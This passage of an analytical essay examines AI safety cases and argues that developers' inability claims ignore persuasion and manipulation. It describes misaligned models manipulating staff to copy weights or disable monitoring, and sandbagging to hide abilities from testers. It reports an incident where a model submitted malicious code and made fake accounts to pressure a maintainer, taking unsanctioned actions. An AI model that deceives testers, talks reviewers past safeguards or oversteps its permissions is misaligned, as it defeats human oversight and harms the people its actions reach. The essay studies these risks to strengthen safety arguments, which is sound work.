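5. The model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it or it learns.
6. The red team is good enough at thinking of strategies, compared with real attackers and the model.

A single success proves that a model has an ability, but to prove that a model can't cause a catastrophe, a developer must rule out every route to one. Each route requires certain abilities, and the developer rules it out by showing that the model lacks at least one of them. For example, a model that knows too little biology can't teach a novice to make a pathogen. But showing that a model lacks this knowledge doesn't rule out a route that needs no biology, or one in which the model persuades a biologist who already has the knowledge.

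A developer listing the ways a model could cause harm can easily leave out persuasion. In one example in *Safety Cases*, an AI system steals the weights of a more powerful one by breaking into the company's servers, and the proxy task is to spot flaws in a login system. An AI system might also get the weights by persuading an employee to copy them, an ability this task wouldn't detect. Clymer and colleagues didn't intend their examples to be complete, and they warned that evaluators often fail to notice threats that a developer has left out. They recommended that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, which regulators would read alongside the developer's safety case.

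*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) added manipulation as the missing route. In its version, a developer that wants to show its model won't copy its own weights out of the company has to support both the claim that the model won't do it through a cyberattack and the claim that it won't do it by manipulating people.

### What it would take to show inability at persuasion

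The most direct way to show that a model can't manipulate people is to have it try under realistic conditions and fail. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example standard, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting that standard takes about 4,600 independent attempts per task with no successes, and the targets have to be human for the test to be realistic. Google's nine manipulation studies had 10,101 participants, so a large developer could run enough attempts for one or two tasks, but probably not for a long list of them.

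The developer would also have to choose the tasks carefully. The large trials have shown that models can change people's opinions, often better than professionals can, so no frontier developer can argue that its model is bad at persuasion. The developer would have to argue that its model can't get particular people to do particular harmful things, such as switching off a monitoring system. In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tested this kind of manipulation.

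Clymer and colleagues also wanted developers to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model is still far from the dangerous ability. Developers can do this by testing the model on easier versions of a task. In persuasion, models already do well on the easier versions, and it isn't clear how much harder the dangerous ones are.

A developer can also argue indirectly, by showing that the model lacks something manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues list three candidates: awareness of its own situation, the ability to plan, and an understanding of what other people believe and want. They consider this approach weaker because the list may be incomplete and a model could make up for one weakness with another strength. A model that understands people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

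The first candidate, that a model doesn't understand its own situation, has become harder to use. In 2025 developers could say that frontier models had only basic knowledge of their situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of some of its simulated experiments because the model was too aware that it was in a simulation. A developer would struggle to argue that such a model doesn't understand its circumstances, though noticing a simulation isn't the same as knowing which employees can reach the model's weights.

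A model that sandbags, or hides its ability from testers, is deceiving them, and deception is part of what a persuasion test is supposed to measure. So a low score is least reliable for the models that are best at manipulation.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Developers can assign probabilities to the parts of a safety case and combine them. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a system's deployment period. Suppose a developer adopts that limit and considers four routes to catastrophe. The figures below are invented.

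| Route | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.02% |
| Cyber | 0.03% |
| AI self-improvement | 0.01% |
| Persuasion | Not tested |

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is true whether or not the routes are independent, so the developer can write:

total risk ≤ 0.02% + 0.03% + 0.01% + persuasion risk = 0.06% + persuasion risk

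The tests give no upper bound for persuasion, and the only bound that holds for any probability is 100%. The total therefore has no useful bound either. To get one, the developer has to assume a figure for persuasion:

| Assumed bound for persuasion | Bound on total risk | Bound on total risk if the developer halves the three tested risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 0.04% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
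| 1% | 1.06% | 1.03% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The developer stays within its limit only if it can justify a figure of 0.04% or less for persuasion. If the lowest figure it can justify is 1%, persuasion accounts for nearly all of the total, and halving the other three risks would hardly lower it, so the developer would do better to spend its next month of testing on persuasion.

A bound is an upper limit on the risk, so the real risk from an untested route such as persuasion may be close to zero. The developer might reasonably ask experts to estimate it, but should then say that the total depends on their judgement and not on its tests.

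Persuasion could also make the tested figures too low. Suppose the 0.03% for cyber came from tests in which the model attacked computers and had nobody to deceive. Real attackers often get a password by asking an employee for it. If the model could do the same, some attacks that failed in the tests would succeed in practice, and the bound for cyber would also be conditional.

### Misuse and misalignment

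An inability argument starts by listing what users or the model itself might do, so it has to cover both misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, and misalignment is when the model pursues a goal that its developer and users didn't intend.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is trying to cause harm | A customer, or someone who has stolen the model | The model |
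| Whom the model might persuade | Voters, fraud victims, officials | The staff who supervise it, or outsiders who could help it |
| What a usage policy can do | Forbid the use and let the developer close the account | Nothing directly, because the model isn't a customer |
| What refusals show | The model declines requests like the ones tested | Little, because the model can act without a request |

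By handling persuasion through usage policies, OpenAI therefore addresses only one of these problems. Monitoring meant to catch customers who misuse the model might also catch a model that manipulates someone, and OpenAI says its safeguards against misuse can supplement those against misalignment. But a misaligned model could work inside the company, where there may be no customer involved.

The Model Spec does apply to the model's own behaviour, but a developer that relies on it is making a trustworthiness argument, because it expects the model not to manipulate people, whether or not it could. The evidence for such arguments is weak. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in simulations, six of the seven models they tested often went ahead with an attack that they said, when asked separately, would harm real people. A model's good answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence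 of how it will act during a difficult task.

Most persuasion trials also resemble misuse more than misalignment, because they typically measure how far a model can move a stranger's opinion in one conversation. A misaligned model inside a company would deal with the same few people for months, while they relied on its work. They might come to trust it, or they might know enough about AI to be suspicious, and the trials can't show which effect would be stronger.

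### "Lack of Autonomous Capability"

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lists five claims the company could use to argue that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. Four concern the model's values, its obedience to instructions, human and AI oversight, and the limits on what it can access. The other, "Lack of Autonomous Capability", is that the model is unable to carry out the harm by itself. The evidence would come from tests of Long-range Autonomy, one of OpenAI's Research Categories.

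OpenAI requires these claims to cover "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. Persuading a person to help is a known vector, and it is plausible for some harms, so on a strict reading OpenAI has to address it. But the requirement seems to apply only to the risks OpenAI tracks. It would cover a model that persuades a technician to help make a pathogen, but not one that incites a massacre.

"Autonomous" is also a risky word in this claim. A model that can't finish a long operation alone might still finish it by getting someone else to do the difficult parts. OpenAI's definition of Long-range Autonomy partly covers this by including successful social engineering "when needed". Whether the claim is sound therefore depends on what OpenAI tests. If the model fails a set of long computer tasks that involve no people, OpenAI has shown only that it can't do those tasks without human help.

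### Google's rule for models below every threshold

Google argues from inability even more plainly. Under version 3.1 of its framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds poses an acceptable risk because "it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm.

Google has a stronger case for this than OpenAI because it has a threshold for manipulation and runs human trials to test for it. In the worked example, Google would have some evidence for the fourth figure, even if the threshold is exploratory. But the thresholds still don't fully support the rule, for two reasons.

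The rule covers significant harm as well as severe harm, but CBRN is the only misuse risk with a threshold set as low as significant harm. A model below every threshold might therefore still cause significant harm through manipulation.

Google also treats manipulation purely as misuse. For misuse risks, it requires deployment safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company, so it could use a model that has reached the manipulation level internally without them. Google's separate rules for misalignment cover high-risk internal use. They apply once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, which could include persuading a supervisor, but it doesn't mention persuasion there.

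### Three replies on OpenAI's behalf

OpenAI could reply that it still studies social engineering and deception in its Research Categories. This is a good reply for misalignment, because if OpenAI finds that a model can deceive its way past safeguards, its argument for those safeguards must still hold despite that ability. But a Research Category has no capability threshold, and OpenAI doesn't promise to test for it before each release. The reply is much weaker for misuse, which those categories mostly leave out.

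A developer could also argue that persuasion needs technical skill to do mass harm. This is true of some routes. If neither the model nor anyone it can reach knows how to make a pathogen, the model can't use persuasion to get one made. But the test results cover only the model's own knowledge. A persuasive model could recruit people who have the skill, and routes such as fraud, incitement and influence over leaders need little technical skill. This argument makes the untested term in the worked example smaller but doesn't remove it.

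OpenAI no longer relies much on claims that its models lack dangerous abilities. Its latest models have reached its thresholds for both biology and cyber, so its case for releasing them depends on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues expected this shift, rating inability arguments strong on practicality but weak on scalability, because an AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and later ones on other arguments, whose methods were less well established.

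A missing persuasion rating can undermine the claim that the safeguards work, even if OpenAI isn't claiming that Astra is unable to cause severe harm. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a control argument includes an inability argument, because the developer has to show that users and the model are unable to get past the controls, and some of those controls are people who could be persuaded.

### When the safeguard is a person

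OpenAI's examples of safeguards against a misaligned model include human approval of the model's actions and human review of its reasoning. Both work only if the model can't talk the reviewer into approving something harmful. OpenAI suggests studies of whether users understand a monitor's warnings and act on them in time. These studies would be even more useful if the model could argue against the warnings.

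This problem arose in practice in July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. AISI (2026) reported in October that the maintainer refused and the attempt caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

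The test conditions differed from ordinary use because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI also couldn't be sure how far the model believed that its targets were real. Mythos 5 was good at hacking, so the incident isn't an example of persuasion making up for a lack of technical skill. But nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, so no customer would have broken a usage policy against manipulation.

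The maintainer's refusal is some evidence that human review works. It is weak evidence that the model was unable to persuade a reviewer, because one failure in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 95%. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, stated that the margin had in several cases been narrow and had rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

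A developer's own reviewers might do better or worse than the maintainer. They know they are dealing with an AI and can read its logs, but they may have already approved thousands of its harmless requests, while the maintainer had no reason to trust a stranger.

Reading the model's reasoning may help less than one would hope. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, an automatic monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. A tired human reviewer could be misled in the same way, even if the model did not intend to mislead anyone.

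A developer could directly measure how often a model persuades reviewers by having it try to get real ones to approve harmless actions that the rules forbid. If the model failed about 300 times in a row, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than 1% of the time with reviewers like those. Requiring a second reviewer's approval would lower the success rate, but by less than multiplying the rates for each reviewer suggests, because an argument that fools one person may well fool the other.

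The developer could also depend less on people. If the model has no access to a system and reviewers can't grant it, the model gains nothing by persuading them. Somebody at the company can presumably still change the permissions, so the developer still has to consider whether the model could persuade a few administrators, but not everyone who approves its work.

### Claims that survive without a persuasion rating

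A developer can keep most of its narrower claims if it names the ability it tested and says whose help it assumed the model would lack. The wordings below are examples and would not hold for every model.

| Possible wording | Can a developer say this without a persuasion rating? |
|---|---|
| "The model is unable to cause a catastrophe." | No. It covers routes that nobody has tested. |
| "The model is safe because it is below all our thresholds." | No, unless the developer adds "for the risks we track". |
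| "In our tests, the model did not give novices enough help to make a known biological weapon." | Yes. It describes a test result. |
| "The model could not complete an attack on a well-defended network without human help." | Yes, but only with the last three words. |
| "We put the total risk below 0.1%, assuming that the model cannot persuade people to do what it can't do itself." | Yes, if it has good evidence for the rest. |
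| "Our safeguards prevent the model from causing severe harm." | Only if they would still work after the model had persuaded a reviewer, or if tests show that it can't. |

OpenAI's own claim in April 2025 about what a model could not do covered only "the areas tracked under the Preparedness Framework", which had included persuasion until that day. The same words in a later document would be a narrower claim, but a reader who didn't know the list had changed couldn't tell.
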